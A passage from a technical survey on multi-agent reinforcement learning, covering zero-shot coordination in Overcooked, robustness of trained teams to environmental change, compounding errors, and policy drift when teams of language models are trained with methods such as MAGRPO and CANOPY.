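The new benchmark makes communication necessary. Cooks see only their immediate surroundings, and often only one of them can see which recipe to cook. In "grounded coordination" kitchens, a cook can give up some reward to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. In "test-time protocol" kitchens, cooks learn only whether a delivered dish was right, so they have to agree on signals during the game. In "demo cook" kitchens, one cook learns what to make by seeing which ingredient the other puts in the pot.

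The table shows average scores in the simpler kitchen of each kind, with ten runs per method. The first number is for self-play and the second for cross-play.

| Training method | Grounded coordination | Test-time protocol | Demo cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play from varied situations | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
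| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Self-play agents avoided the penalty for pressing the button by using private signals, such as an ingredient left on a counter. Strangers misread these signals and lost points by repeatedly delivering the wrong dish. Starting from varied situations helped most in the demo cook kitchen, but agents still couldn't learn from it what a stranger's signal meant.

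No method solved any of the benchmark's six new kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play's scores dropped the least with new partners, but mainly because its agents also scored poorly with their own partners. Its pool of training partners was fairly small, so a larger one might have done better.

The gap between self-play and cross-play scores also depends on how researchers implement the same algorithm. In the original Cramped Room kitchen, *OvercookedV2* reports scores of 259 in self-play and 257 in cross-play for ordinary PPO agents, while *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports 253 and 187 for a similar baseline. To test for the effect of implementation, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* proposes pairing agents from different implementations of an algorithm, not just different random seeds. This test is more realistic because independent designers are unlikely to use identical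 code.

### One partner in many environments

Jha and colleagues kept a single self-play partner and varied the environment instead. Their method, cross-environment cooperation, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\,J_m(\pi_C,\pi_C)$$

where $m$ is a layout drawn from a large set $\mathcal{M}$. The hope is that an agent that has to cooperate in many layouts will learn habits that also suit new partners.

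The first experiment used a small game in which two agents earn points for standing on different green squares. Agents trained in one layout with one partner learned fixed rules such as "red goes up, blue goes down" and failed with partners who had learned the reverse. Fictitious Co-Play agents could respond to a partner's choice, but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained on random layouts scored 0.931 with new partners in a layout they had never seen, where perfect play would score 0.955.

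Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable Overcooked kitchens, and left the five original kitchens out of its training set. They trained every method for three billion steps. Cross-environment agents, which trained in the generated kitchens, still had higher cross-play scores in the five original kitchens than agents that had trained in them, including those trained with Fictitious Co-Play. In 100 new kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero. Training the cross-environment agents for another 100 million steps in a single kitchen improved their play there but made them worse in unfamiliar ones.

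Eighty people also played with the agents, 40 in each of two original kitchens. Cross-environment agents scored higher with them than Fictitious Co-Play agents, but lower than agents trained by E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner and trains the agent to predict the partner's actions. Unlike the cross-environment agents, the E3T agents had trained in these kitchens. People still rated the cross-environment agents as more adaptable and less frustrating. These agents collided with people less often, partly because they got out of the way even when this lowered the score.

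This is good evidence that varied environments can teach more general cooperation than varied partners in a single environment. It is still consistent with *OvercookedV2*, because Jha and colleagues tested only in fully visible environments. Unfamiliar situations cause many of the failures in the original Overcooked kitchens, and agents trained in many kitchens encounter fewer of them.

Varying the environment may not help when the choice is arbitrary. If the levers changed position and payoff in every episode, agents would learn to look for the highest payoff, but they would still need a way to break ties. Agents from one training run might learn to pick the leftmost of the best levers, and agents from another the rightmost. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines many environments with a population of partners, which would at least expose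 agents to both rules.

### Learning about a partner during play

An agent that can't know a stranger's convention in advance can try to work it out during play, but it has to do so quickly because a new teammate may be there for only a few minutes. MEAL's learning cook had 100 million steps with each partner.

Shih and colleagues make this easier by separating what the agent knows about the task from what it knows about the partner. Their network multiplies two sets of action probabilities:

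$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto g^{\text{task}}(a\mid s)\,g^{\text{partner}}_i(a\mid z)$$

where $z$ is a summary of the state that the task module passes to the module for partner $i$. Training pushes the task module towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. If two of four levers are equally good and partners are evenly divided between them, the task module gives each a probability of one half. With a new partner, the agent starts a fresh partner module but keeps the task module, so it only has to find out which of the two levers this partner prefers. It still has to update its parameters, and its existing knowledge helps only if the new partner resembles the earlier ones.

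Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, trained an agent to adapt to new partners in context, without updating its parameters. They first trained 36 Overcooked partners with hidden preferences, such as standing still or avoiding dishes, and a best response to each. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, then learned to predict the best response's next action from up to five earlier episodes with the same partner. Agents in the mixed-pool Prisoner's Dilemma experiments also learned to adapt in context.

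Across five kitchens, CooT agents averaged 68.8 points with unseen partners, while a population method that used the same kind of partners averaged 56.2. Continuing to train the population agent on each new partner raised its score only to 56.3. CooT agents improved over their first 15 episodes with a new partner. When Wang and colleagues suddenly switched the partner, the agents recovered within one to six episodes. In a study with 36 people, half chose CooT as the best of four partners.

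CooT agents start with no record of a new partner, so they play the first episodes without knowing its preferences. But performance fell when the record held more than five episodes, which Wang and colleagues attribute to outdated information. The test partners came from the same generator as the training partners, so they differed only in ways the generator could produce.

Even with these partners, CooT agents earned on average only 57% of what a best response would have earned. The true share may be lower, because *JaxAHT* found that reinforcement learning from scratch underestimates how well a best response can do.

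### The cost of testing a partner

Agents trained to adapt can fail to settle on a convention when they meet each other. Suppose two players in a repeated lever game each choose the lever the other chose last. If they start on different levers, they swap levers forever. Agents trained only with inflexible partners also learn to accept any convention they meet, even a poor one that a new partner would readily abandon.

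Sriraman and colleagues designed ConventionPlay for partners who differ in how far they can adapt. They first train partners that each follow one convention, then partners that can adapt to some conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both groups and isn't told which kind of partner it has. It therefore learns to try a better convention first and to switch to its partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow.

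Trying a better convention costs reward while the agents are out of step. Suppose a game lasts $T$ rounds, the partner's current convention pays $v$ per round and a better one pays $w$. The agent spends $k$ rounds earning nothing while it finds out whether the partner can switch. If the chance of this is $q$, testing the partner is worthwhile only if

$$q>\frac{k\,v}{(T-k)(w-v)}$$

If an agent has 20 rounds with a new partner and spends four of them, at zero payoff, testing whether the partner can switch to a better convention, the test is worthwhile only when the chance of a partner who can switch is high enough. When the current convention yields 0.5 per round and the better one yields 1, that chance must exceed 25%. When the current convention yields 0.8, testing only breaks even if every partner can switch. With 100 rounds and the same four-round test, the break-even chance in this second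 case falls to about 17%.

Sriraman and colleagues tested their method, ConventionPlay, in a 20-round matching game, a task where two agents meet at one of six landmarks, and a simulated manufacturing task. When conventions differed in value, they report gains of 10 to 50% with adaptive partners and losses of up to 5% with fixed ones. With a fixed partner who followed the worst convention in the matching game, ConventionPlay agents tried alternatives for three to six rounds, whereas most other agents adopted the partner's convention within one to three. The average loss was smaller than expected from this delay, probably because many fixed partners followed better conventions, which gave the agent less reason to keep trying alternatives.

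In the matching game with a different payoff for every convention, the better version of ConventionPlay scored 36.6 with fixed partners, slightly below Fictitious Co-Play's 37.4. With adaptive partners, it scored 52.6 and Fictitious Co-Play scored 24.0. The gain with adaptive partners was also large in the manufacturing task, where agents trained only to follow often waited for each other to commit. But in one version of that task, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, about 9% below the best alternative's 81.3.

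The designer must specify how many conventions exist, and the method identifies them from how well training partners score with one another. Sriraman and colleagues tested it only with two agents and small sets of conventions. With more conventions, an agent would have more alternatives to try before giving way. It could also mistake a slow learner for a fixed partner, for example if the partner needs ten rounds to change its behaviour and the agent gives up after six.

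## How trained teams fail when the environment changes

Freezing a team's policies prevents drift, and keeping the same members together avoids mismatched conventions. The team can still fail when its environment changes, because it has learned to act only in the situations that arose in training.

### Five kinds of change

Any part of the Markov game can be different after training, including how episodes start, and so can what the agents see of it.

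A team trained with one starting line-up of units may do badly with another. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a standard set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how each SMAC battle always begins with the same units in the same positions, while SMAC's successor, SMACv2, randomises both.

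When the dynamics change, the same action has a different result. If several agents control a building's heating and cooling, moving them to a colder climate changes how the rooms respond to each setting. A change in observations alters what the agents see but not the world itself, for example by adding noise to the positions of enemy units. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) test teams under both changes in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*.

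Rewards can change too. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) use simulated walking tasks in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent controls part of a robot, and the team loses reward when the robot's speed differs from a target. The target is between 0.8 and 1.2 in training but can be 0.6 or 1.4 in testing. A frozen policy that doesn't observe the target can't adjust to a new one, because it no longer learns from rewards.

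Finally, an outside opponent can change its strategy, for example by attacking the weakest unit instead of the nearest. An opponent with a fixed strategy is part of the dynamics, as in the induced decision process, but it reacts to the team's actions, so the team can partly control the opponent's behavior.

### How errors compound over an episode

If each of four agents independently takes a wrong action with probability 0.001 per step, the team has about a 2% chance ($0.999^{4000}$) of making no errors in 1,000 steps. A single agent would have a 37% chance.

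The damage from errors depends on whether the team can recover. If one error ruins the rest of the episode, the team works properly for only about 245 of the 1,000 steps on average. If the team recovers within five steps of each error, its four or so errors disrupt about 20 steps in total.

More generally, let $\epsilon$ be the team's chance of an error per step and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. If errors are rare, the team makes one with probability of about $\epsilon H$, on average halfway through the episode. If it never recovers, it loses about $\epsilon H^2/2$ steps on average. If it loses at most $\mu$ steps per error, the average loss is at most about $\mu\epsilon H$. Doubling the length of the episode quadruples the loss if the team never recovers, but only doubles the upper limit on the loss if it does.

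Most of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert's actions. The expert's data contain only states that the expert reached, so after a mistake the learner may be in a state the data don't cover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can keep errors from growing quadratically with the length of the episode. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), the growth can be linear if the learner also trains on states it reaches itself and the expert could recover from any single wrong action with only a small, fixed loss in performance. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in continuous control, errors can grow exponentially with episode length even when both the expert and the learner are simple.

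Agents trained by reinforcement learning see more of their own mistakes than agents trained by imitation do, because they explore. But exploration usually fades, and a changed environment can lead the team to states it never reached while exploring.

Tight coordination makes recovery harder. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) gives the example of a "car crash", in which one agent's deviation causes a joint failure that even an expert couldn't repair. *SMACv2* (2022) describes a SMAC battle in which six units must block a narrow corridor against 24 attackers. If one unit leaves the line, the attackers can get through the gap and surround the other five.

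Errors can also spread, because one agent's unusual action puts its teammates in states they didn't train on. Suppose an error by any of the four agents causes each teammate to err at the next step with probability $q$. At $q = 0.1$, a single error leads to about 1.4 errors in total, including the first. At $q = 0.5$, it leads to about 220, because the agents keep disturbing one another. If we assume that errors are independent, we can therefore greatly underestimate how many occur.

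### Withstanding a disturbance and recovering from it

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure robustness and resilience separately. Robustness is the return a team earns while a disturbance continues. Resilience, their measure of recovery, is the return it earns after the disturbance has stopped, in an episode that starts from the state the disturbance left behind. A team may have either one without the other. For example, it may cope with constant noise in its observations but get stuck when it starts in an unfamiliar position.

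Researchers ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, quadrotors, traffic lights and power grids. They tested 13 types of disturbance to the agents' observations, their actions or the environment. Teams that performed better under normal conditions also coped better with mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not reliably predict robustness to another. A team that coped with noise in its actions could still fail when its observations were noisy, and a team that coped with small disturbances to every agent could fail when a larger one affected a single agent. Li and colleagues call these kinds of robustness uncorrelated, though their statistical test shows only that correlations between kinds are lower than those within a kind.

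Robustness and resilience also kept changing after ordinary performance had levelled off in training. A team can therefore get worse at handling a changed environment while its reward curve stays flat.

### From near-perfect wins to collapse

SMAC's enemy units are unusually easy to overfit to. *SMAClite* (2023) found that changing the difficulty level of the game's built-in player, or removing that player, did not affect the enemies' behaviour in three SMAC battles. The units follow a single order to advance towards a set point and attack whatever they meet. Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-Hard*, argue that agents learn to exploit this script's weaknesses rather than to fight well in general.

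Kim, Byeon and colleagues trained teams in SMAX, a faster version of SMAC in which researchers can easily change the enemy's strategy. Some teams learned with MAPPO and others with QMIX, which combines the agents' individual value estimates into a value for the whole team. Both kinds of team won almost every battle against the opponent they had trained against, but their win rates collapsed when the opponent's strategy changed.

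One possible remedy is to train teams against several opponents. Kim, Byeon and colleagues created 63 enemy strategies by varying how enemies moved, chose targets and attacked. They combined each strategy with three starting distances, giving 189 configurations. They trained teams on 3, 10 or 30 of these and tested them on 3, 5 or 10 others. Each method trained for 10 million steps on each of five battles, with eight random seeds.

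They also added context inference to MAPPO. A recurrent network summarised what each agent had seen, so that the agent could work out which kind of opponent it faced and adjust. Two other methods, M3DDPG and M3PPO, trained agents to withstand worst-case disturbances to their actions. The table gives percentage win rates, first for configurations used in training and then for unseen ones.

| Method | 3 in training | 10 in training | 30 in training | Overall |
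|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 / 66.5 | 53.7 / 19.7 | 53.5 / 17.2 | 61.0 / 34.5 |
| MAPPO with context inference | 83.3 / 75.2 | 56.4 / 27.0 | 53.6 / 18.2 | 64.4 / 40.1 |
| QMIX | 63.7 / 61.5 | 58.3 / 16.8 | 52.2 / 23.4 | 58.1 / 33.9 |
| M3DDPG | 7.0 / 6.7 | 15.6 / 0.3 | 15.1 / 1.0 | 12.6 / 2.7 |
| M3PPO | 42.1 / 34.5 | 31.7 / 1.8 | 46.5 / 9.5 | 40.1 / 15.3 |
| LEICA | 94.9 / 89.4 | 76.1 / 55.1 | 63.5 / 33.9 | 78.2 / 59.5 |

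When MAPPO was trained on ten configurations, its win rate was almost two-thirds lower on unseen ones, and context inference recovered only a small part of the drop. Yet each unseen configuration was fairly similar to a training one, matching it in four of the six settings the researchers varied.

The drop was larger with 10 or 30 training configurations than with 3, but this doesn't show that variety is harmful. The test configurations also differed, and because total training was fixed, a team had about 3.3 million steps for each of 3 configurations but only about 330,000 for each of 30.

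### Rewarding influence over the opponent

Kim, Byeon and colleagues argue that a team needs to recognise its opponent and also learn which of its own actions change what that opponent does. Their method, LEICA, encourages this learning with an extra reward.

LEICA first divides the state into quantities that the team's actions change directly, such as its own positions and the enemies' health, and quantities that the opponent mainly controls, such as the enemies' positions. It trains one network to predict the effects of each agent's actions on the first set and another to predict how the second set will develop. Agent $i$ then receives the extra reward

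$$r_i^{\text{int}}=\sum_j w_j\Big(\big|\hat s'_j(a_i)-s_j\big|-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_i}\big|\hat s'_j(a)-s_j\big|\Big)$$

where $s_j$ is a quantity that the team changes directly and $\hat s'_j(a_i)$ is its predicted value after action $a_i$. The bracket is positive if the action changes $s_j$ more than the agent's actions usually would. The weight $w_j$ is large if a small change in $s_j$ would strongly affect either the opponent's predicted response or the critic's estimate of the team's return. Early in training, the weights depend mostly on the opponent's response. For example, an agent may be rewarded for moving because the enemies will follow it.

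LEICA raised MAPPO's overall win rate from 61.0% to 78.2% on training configurations and from 34.5% to 59.5% on unseen ones. The extra reward accounts for most of the improvement. In the tests with ten training configurations, removing that reward cut the win rate on unseen configurations from 56.5% to 28.1%. These tests used a version in which the researchers divided the state by hand.

It is less clear that influence over the opponent explains the improvement, because the team still won 37.1% of unseen battles when the weights used only the critic's estimates. The extra reward depends on the size of a change, not its direction, so the agents have to learn from the ordinary reward whether the change is useful. LEICA's teams still won far fewer battles on unseen configurations than on familiar ones.

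To test how well the teams tolerated errors, Kim, Byeon and colleagues replaced some of the agents' actions with random ones. With ten training configurations and 20% of actions replaced, LEICA won 12.0% of unseen battles and MAPPO won 2.7%. With 40% replaced, neither won any. The main experiments used only opponents that didn't learn, so they don't show whether LEICA would help against one that adapts to the team.

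### Training on varied environments

Training on varied environments, often called domain randomisation, maximises average return over a set of environments $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{Y}}\,J(\pi;y)$$

where $J(\pi;y)$ is the team's expected return in environment $y$. This can cover any of the five kinds of change, provided that the designer can simulate it. For a change in rewards, the agents also need some way to observe which reward applies. Jha and colleagues' cooks, which trained in generated kitchens, show that the method can work well with enough variety. But on SMAX, even 30 configurations didn't prepare teams for small changes within the same set of strategies.

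Variety in teammates' behaviour can also help agents learn to recover from errors. In *R2BC* (2025), a person demonstrates the task for one agent at a time while the others act on their own. Agents trained this way performed about as well as those trained with two standard methods for reducing compounding errors, which both relied on an expert that could control the whole team. The paper suggests that the teammates' varied behaviour acts like deliberately added noise, giving the demonstrator more chances to show how to recover.

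Teams trained on varied conditions usually learn more slowly or perform worse at first. MAPPO won almost every battle when it trained against one opponent, but when it trained on several configurations, it won only 54% to 76% of battles on the ones it had seen in training. Some of those configurations may have been harder, so variety may not explain all of the difference. Deng and colleagues also note that many algorithms have trouble converging on SMACv2's randomised battles.

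More variety won't help if the policy can't represent the new task. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026), MAPPO and QMIX won every battle on a small map but couldn't play on a larger one, because their networks had a fixed set of outputs and the larger map had more enemies to attack.

### Training for the worst case

Robust training instead tries to maximise return in the worst environment within a chosen set $\mathcal{P}$:

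$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi;P)$$

Agents in a team must prepare for the same worst case. If one heating controller prepares for a cold spell and another for a heatwave, they may work against each other. From a set of possible environments, Qu and colleagues find the one that is worst for the whole team and base each agent's values on it. They prove that the agents' individual choices then together form the best joint action for that environment, if the same is true under ordinary training in each environment in the set.

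One version of their method assumes that with probability $\rho$ the worst possible thing happens at the next step. If the worst outcome is a failure state worth zero, the learning target becomes

$$y=r+\gamma(1-\rho)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

This is ordinary Q-learning with a smaller discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the discount factor falls to 0.891, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about nine. A large $\rho$ can therefore make a team too short-sighted. A second version shifts up to $\rho$ of the probability from the best next states towards failure.

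Qu and colleagues tested both versions on simulated heating and cooling control. They trained QMIX and two related methods for combining agents' values, VDN and QTRAN, five times each. The table shows normalised rewards for ordinary training and for the second robust version.

| Change after training | Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season | Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 |
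| Season | Robust | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 |
| Climate and season | Ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| Climate and season | Robust | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |

Robust training helped only slightly when the season changed. When the climate changed as well, it raised VDN's reward by 43%. QMIX and QTRAN gained 9% and 12%, but with five runs, differences of that size could be due to chance. An earlier robust method that trains on several environments scored 0.624 with VDN when both changed, almost the same as the new method, but it did much worse than ordinary training when only the season changed.

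In a StarCraft battle with noisy observations, robust teams won more often than ordinary ones when $\rho$ was small, but their advantage shrank as $\rho$ grew. Caution can undermine cooperation here much as it does for risk-averse agents in the Stag Hunt.

Robust training guarantees a minimum return only if the new environment lies within $\mathcal{P}$. M3PPO and M3DDPG trained against disturbances to the agents' own actions, so their failure against new enemy strategies is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another. M3DDPG also lost most battles against familiar opponents, which suggests that it hadn't learned the task properly.

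Training teams to handle change has widely varying effects on their performance under familiar conditions. M3PPO's win rate was 21 percentage points lower than MAPPO's on familiar configurations, but Qu and colleagues report that robust training sometimes improved performance in the original environment. They attribute this to fewer errors from partial observability, though in the version with a lower discount factor, the lower factor may also have made learning more stable. They chose $\rho$ by testing teams in two other climates, which a designer can do only with some idea of how conditions might change.

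Better tuning may bring similar benefits. By choosing the best settings for each task, Li and colleagues raised ordinary performance by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. These figures are probably too high, because they chose the settings using the same scores. But the settings also made a separate robust training method 66% more robust.

### Inferring the environment during an episode

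Context inference lets a frozen policy change its behaviour when it detects a different environment. It can handle changes in dynamics, observations or opponents that leave clear signs early in the episode, but it can't detect a change in rewards alone unless the agents observe the rewards or some sign of them.

The method works best when the team has already learned what to do in each situation. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, trained an agent separately against each of several opponents. When it met an opponent drawn at random from this group, the agent averaged what it had learned:

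$$Q(s,a)=\sum_k b_k\,Q_k(s,a)$$

Here $Q_k$ is the value the agent learned against opponent $k$, and $b_k$ is its current belief that it faces that opponent. An agent with a classifier that updated these beliefs during play did better than one trained directly on the mixture, though its results varied more.

Those opponents were all familiar, and only how often each appeared was new. On SMAX, the strategies themselves were new, so the team had no learned response to select, which may explain why context inference helped less there. It did not visibly reduce ordinary performance, however, and it raised MAPPO's overall win rate on familiar configurations from 61.0% to 64.4%. Its main drawbacks are that it requires extra training and that the team takes time to recognise a change, by which point it may already have made an irreversible mistake.

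### Learning after deployment

A team that keeps learning can in principle adapt to any of the five changes, including a change in rewards, if it receives useful feedback. It also collects data from the states that its own errors lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) applies this idea in a method called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert gives the correct action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) explains that this makes errors grow linearly with episode length instead of quadratically.

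DAgger needs an expert who can judge unfamiliar states, and the number of training rounds it needs grows with episode length. Without an expert, the team has to learn from rewards, which means exploring in the real environment, where mistakes may have serious consequences. Methods with centralised critics also usually rely on full information, as Hu and colleagues point out, and the team may not have it once deployed.

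Updating the policies also brings back drift and forgetting. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, for example, further training in one kitchen made the cooks worse in unfamiliar ones. The designer can keep a frozen copy of the old policies for the original environment, but then the team needs a reliable way to tell when to switch back to it.

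## Drift when language-model teams are trained by reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train teams of language models, and continued training can make these teams drift too. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights determine the probability of each next token, so they define its policy. In most of this work, an action is a whole message, and the agent observes its instructions and any messages it has received.

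Typically, one agent proposes a solution, another checks it, and they exchange messages until they finish or reach a limit. A program then scores the result, for example by running tests on their code. Training makes messages from high-scoring conversations more likely and those from low-scoring ones less likely. The agents may share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions, or each may have its own weights.

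### Comparing several attempts at the same task

Training a centralised critic for language models is expensive and unstable, according to *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids the need for one by having the model attempt the same task several times. If the attempts earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $g$ is

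$$A_g=\frac{r_g-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this to teams in a method called MAGRPO. The team makes $G$ joint attempts, and every agent learns from the same advantage, which is the team's return minus the group average:

$$A^{(g)}=R^{(g)}-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}R^{(k)}$$

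For example, suppose one agent writes a helper function and another writes the main program that should use it. Four attempts receive rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.5, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.3. Both agents become more likely to write what they wrote in the first two attempts.

If the helper function in the second attempt had a bug and the main program worked around it, the helper agent would still get an advantage of 0.1. Such errors average out over many attempts if better helper functions lead to higher returns. But if the main program always works without the helper function, the helper agent's choices don't affect the return, so the return provides no signal for improving them.

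*MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that in long conversations, attempts at the same task diverge as the agents respond to each other, so later messages answer different prompts. Ordinary GRPO still compares these messages as if the prompts were the same, so a good reply in a conversation that went wrong earlier may get a negative advantage.

### MAGRPO's writing and coding teams

Liu and colleagues first trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to write together. The agents wrote a short and a long summary of a Reddit post in one task, and expanded a paper's abstract into two parts of an introduction in the other. Liu and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B to write a helper function and a main function without communicating. They compared the pairs with single models, using one with four billion parameters for writing and one with seven billion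 for coding.

The table shows the percentage of the maximum return for writing and the percentage of tests passed for coding. HumanEval is a standard set of programming problems, and CoopHumanEval is a set that Liu and colleagues assembled from problems that two agents can usefully divide.

| Method | Summaries | Introductions | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 36.7 | 44.9 | 64.8 | 63.4 |
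| Single model, trained with GRPO | – | – | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two untrained agents in parallel | 23.2 | 59.6 | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two untrained agents in sequence | 21.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Two untrained agents with one discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 94.5 | 93.1 | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO, several turns | – | – | 68.4 | 75.0 |

The writing results show that the agents learned to meet a joint target, but not necessarily that they wrote better. The reward measured the length of the texts, how many words they shared and how many transition words they contained, but not whether a summary was accurate. Most of the gain on summaries came from the score for length and structure, which rose from 26% for untrained agents working in parallel to 99% after training. None of the writing baselines had been trained on this reward.

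The coding comparison is fairer because it includes a trained single model. On HumanEval, the one-turn team did worse than that model. The team with several turns did slightly better, but it also received error messages from running its code. On CoopHumanEval, both teams beat the single model.

Liu and colleagues averaged the coding results over ten runs. Returns generally rose over 1,500 to 2,000 training steps, although the writers' styles briefly diverged in the first 100 steps of the summary task. The main agent often added fallback code or made minor changes to the helper's work, so a high return doesn't show that the team needed both agents.

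### Four causes of drift in long tasks

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, studied how prolonged training can degrade a language model's policy. They use "policy drift" more broadly than this report has so far, to mean a growing mismatch between the model's behavior and the assumptions behind its updates. Their method, CANOPY, addresses four causes of this drift.

One cause of drift is a training objective that does nothing to keep the model close to its starting version. When a model trains repeatedly on a few tasks, the training keeps reinforcing the same successful responses, and the model stops trying others. This lowers its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. CANOPY adds a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

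The second is a gap between the policy that collected the data and the one being updated. Developers often divide a batch of conversations into parts and update the model after each part, so later updates use conversations from a slightly older policy. CANOPY makes one update per batch.

The third is weighting that discounts long episodes. If the algorithm averages the loss within each episode before averaging across episodes, a token in a 20,000-token episode counts for a tenth as much as one in a 2,000-token episode. This gives less weight to long episodes in which the agent recovered from mistakes. CANOPY gives every token the agent writes the same weight.

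Finally, a reward for partial progress may favour behaviour that doesn't lead to success. CANOPY rewards only attempts that pass every test.

However, an all-or-nothing reward produces no advantage if every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

For a task with a 5% success rate, the chance that a group of attempts includes both successes and failures is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32, so CANOPY uses 32. But at a 99% success rate, even 32 attempts give a mixed group only 28% of the time, so the model learns little from tasks it has mastered.

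### Which of CANOPY's remedies mattered

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to complete everyday tasks across simulated apps. Each of the 90 training steps used the same 90 tasks, with up to 50 turns per attempt. CANOPY raised the success rate on new tasks from 22.8% to 79.5%. The researchers then retrained the model, changing one setting at a time.

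| Training | Success rate (%) | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full CANOPY | 79.5 | 0.217 |
| Reward for partial success | 77.7 | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within episodes first | 74.1 | 0.140 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5 | 0.093 |
| No anchor | 72.5 | 0.038 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1 | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1 | 0.036 |

The runs with and without the anchor were almost identical for the first half of training. After about step 70, entropy collapsed in the run without the anchor, and its success rate on validation tasks stopped improving. This is good evidence of a loss of diversity, but the model did not lose skills it had already learned.

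The evidence for the other causes is weaker. Making two updates per batch also doubled the total number of updates and made each one noisier, so Pu and colleagues don't attribute the whole drop to outdated data. The run with eight attempts used only a quarter as many conversations. Each version had only one training run, so the small difference from rewarding partial success could be due to chance.

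Faults in the training environment can also be mistaken for a limit on learning. Runs stalled at a success rate of about 47% before Pu and colleagues fixed their simulator, and comparable runs reached 73% to 74% afterward.

A modified version of CANOPY also raised Qwen3.5-9B's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, from 31.3% to 47.9%. Both experiments trained single agents, so they don't show whether the same remedies would preserve cooperation in a team.

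### Why teams need more than the same remedies

If a team makes only one update per batch, every agent learns from conversations between the current policies. But the agents still update at the same time, so their changes can conflict, as when both robots in the corridor switched lanes.

Reusing a batch for several updates makes this worse. An agent can compare the old and new probabilities of its own messages, but the comparison doesn't show how its teammates have changed.

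Loss of diversity can also spread through a team. If a planner always gives its instructions in the same form, the agent that carries them out never learns to handle any other. The team may keep scoring well, but that agent may fail when paired with a different planner, just as agents trained in self-play often fail with new partners.

### The cost of staying close to the starting model

The usual anchor is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a current policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_0$, it is

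$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $y$ is a possible response. Training then maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. For a single decision, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

A penalty that limits drift can also preserve faults. Suppose a model starts by checking its teammate's work only 1% of the time, and checking earns a reward of 1 while not checking earns 0. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy checks only 7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it checks 99.6% of the time, but the weaker penalty also does much less to prevent unwanted changes.

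The penalty also discourages good changes as much as bad ones. If a model starts out cooperating half the time, moving to 90% cooperation incurs the same penalty as moving to 10%. To protect cooperation that a team learned during training, developers could instead anchor the agents to a saved copy from when they were cooperating well. But if the developers kept replacing that copy with newer ones, the team could still drift gradually.

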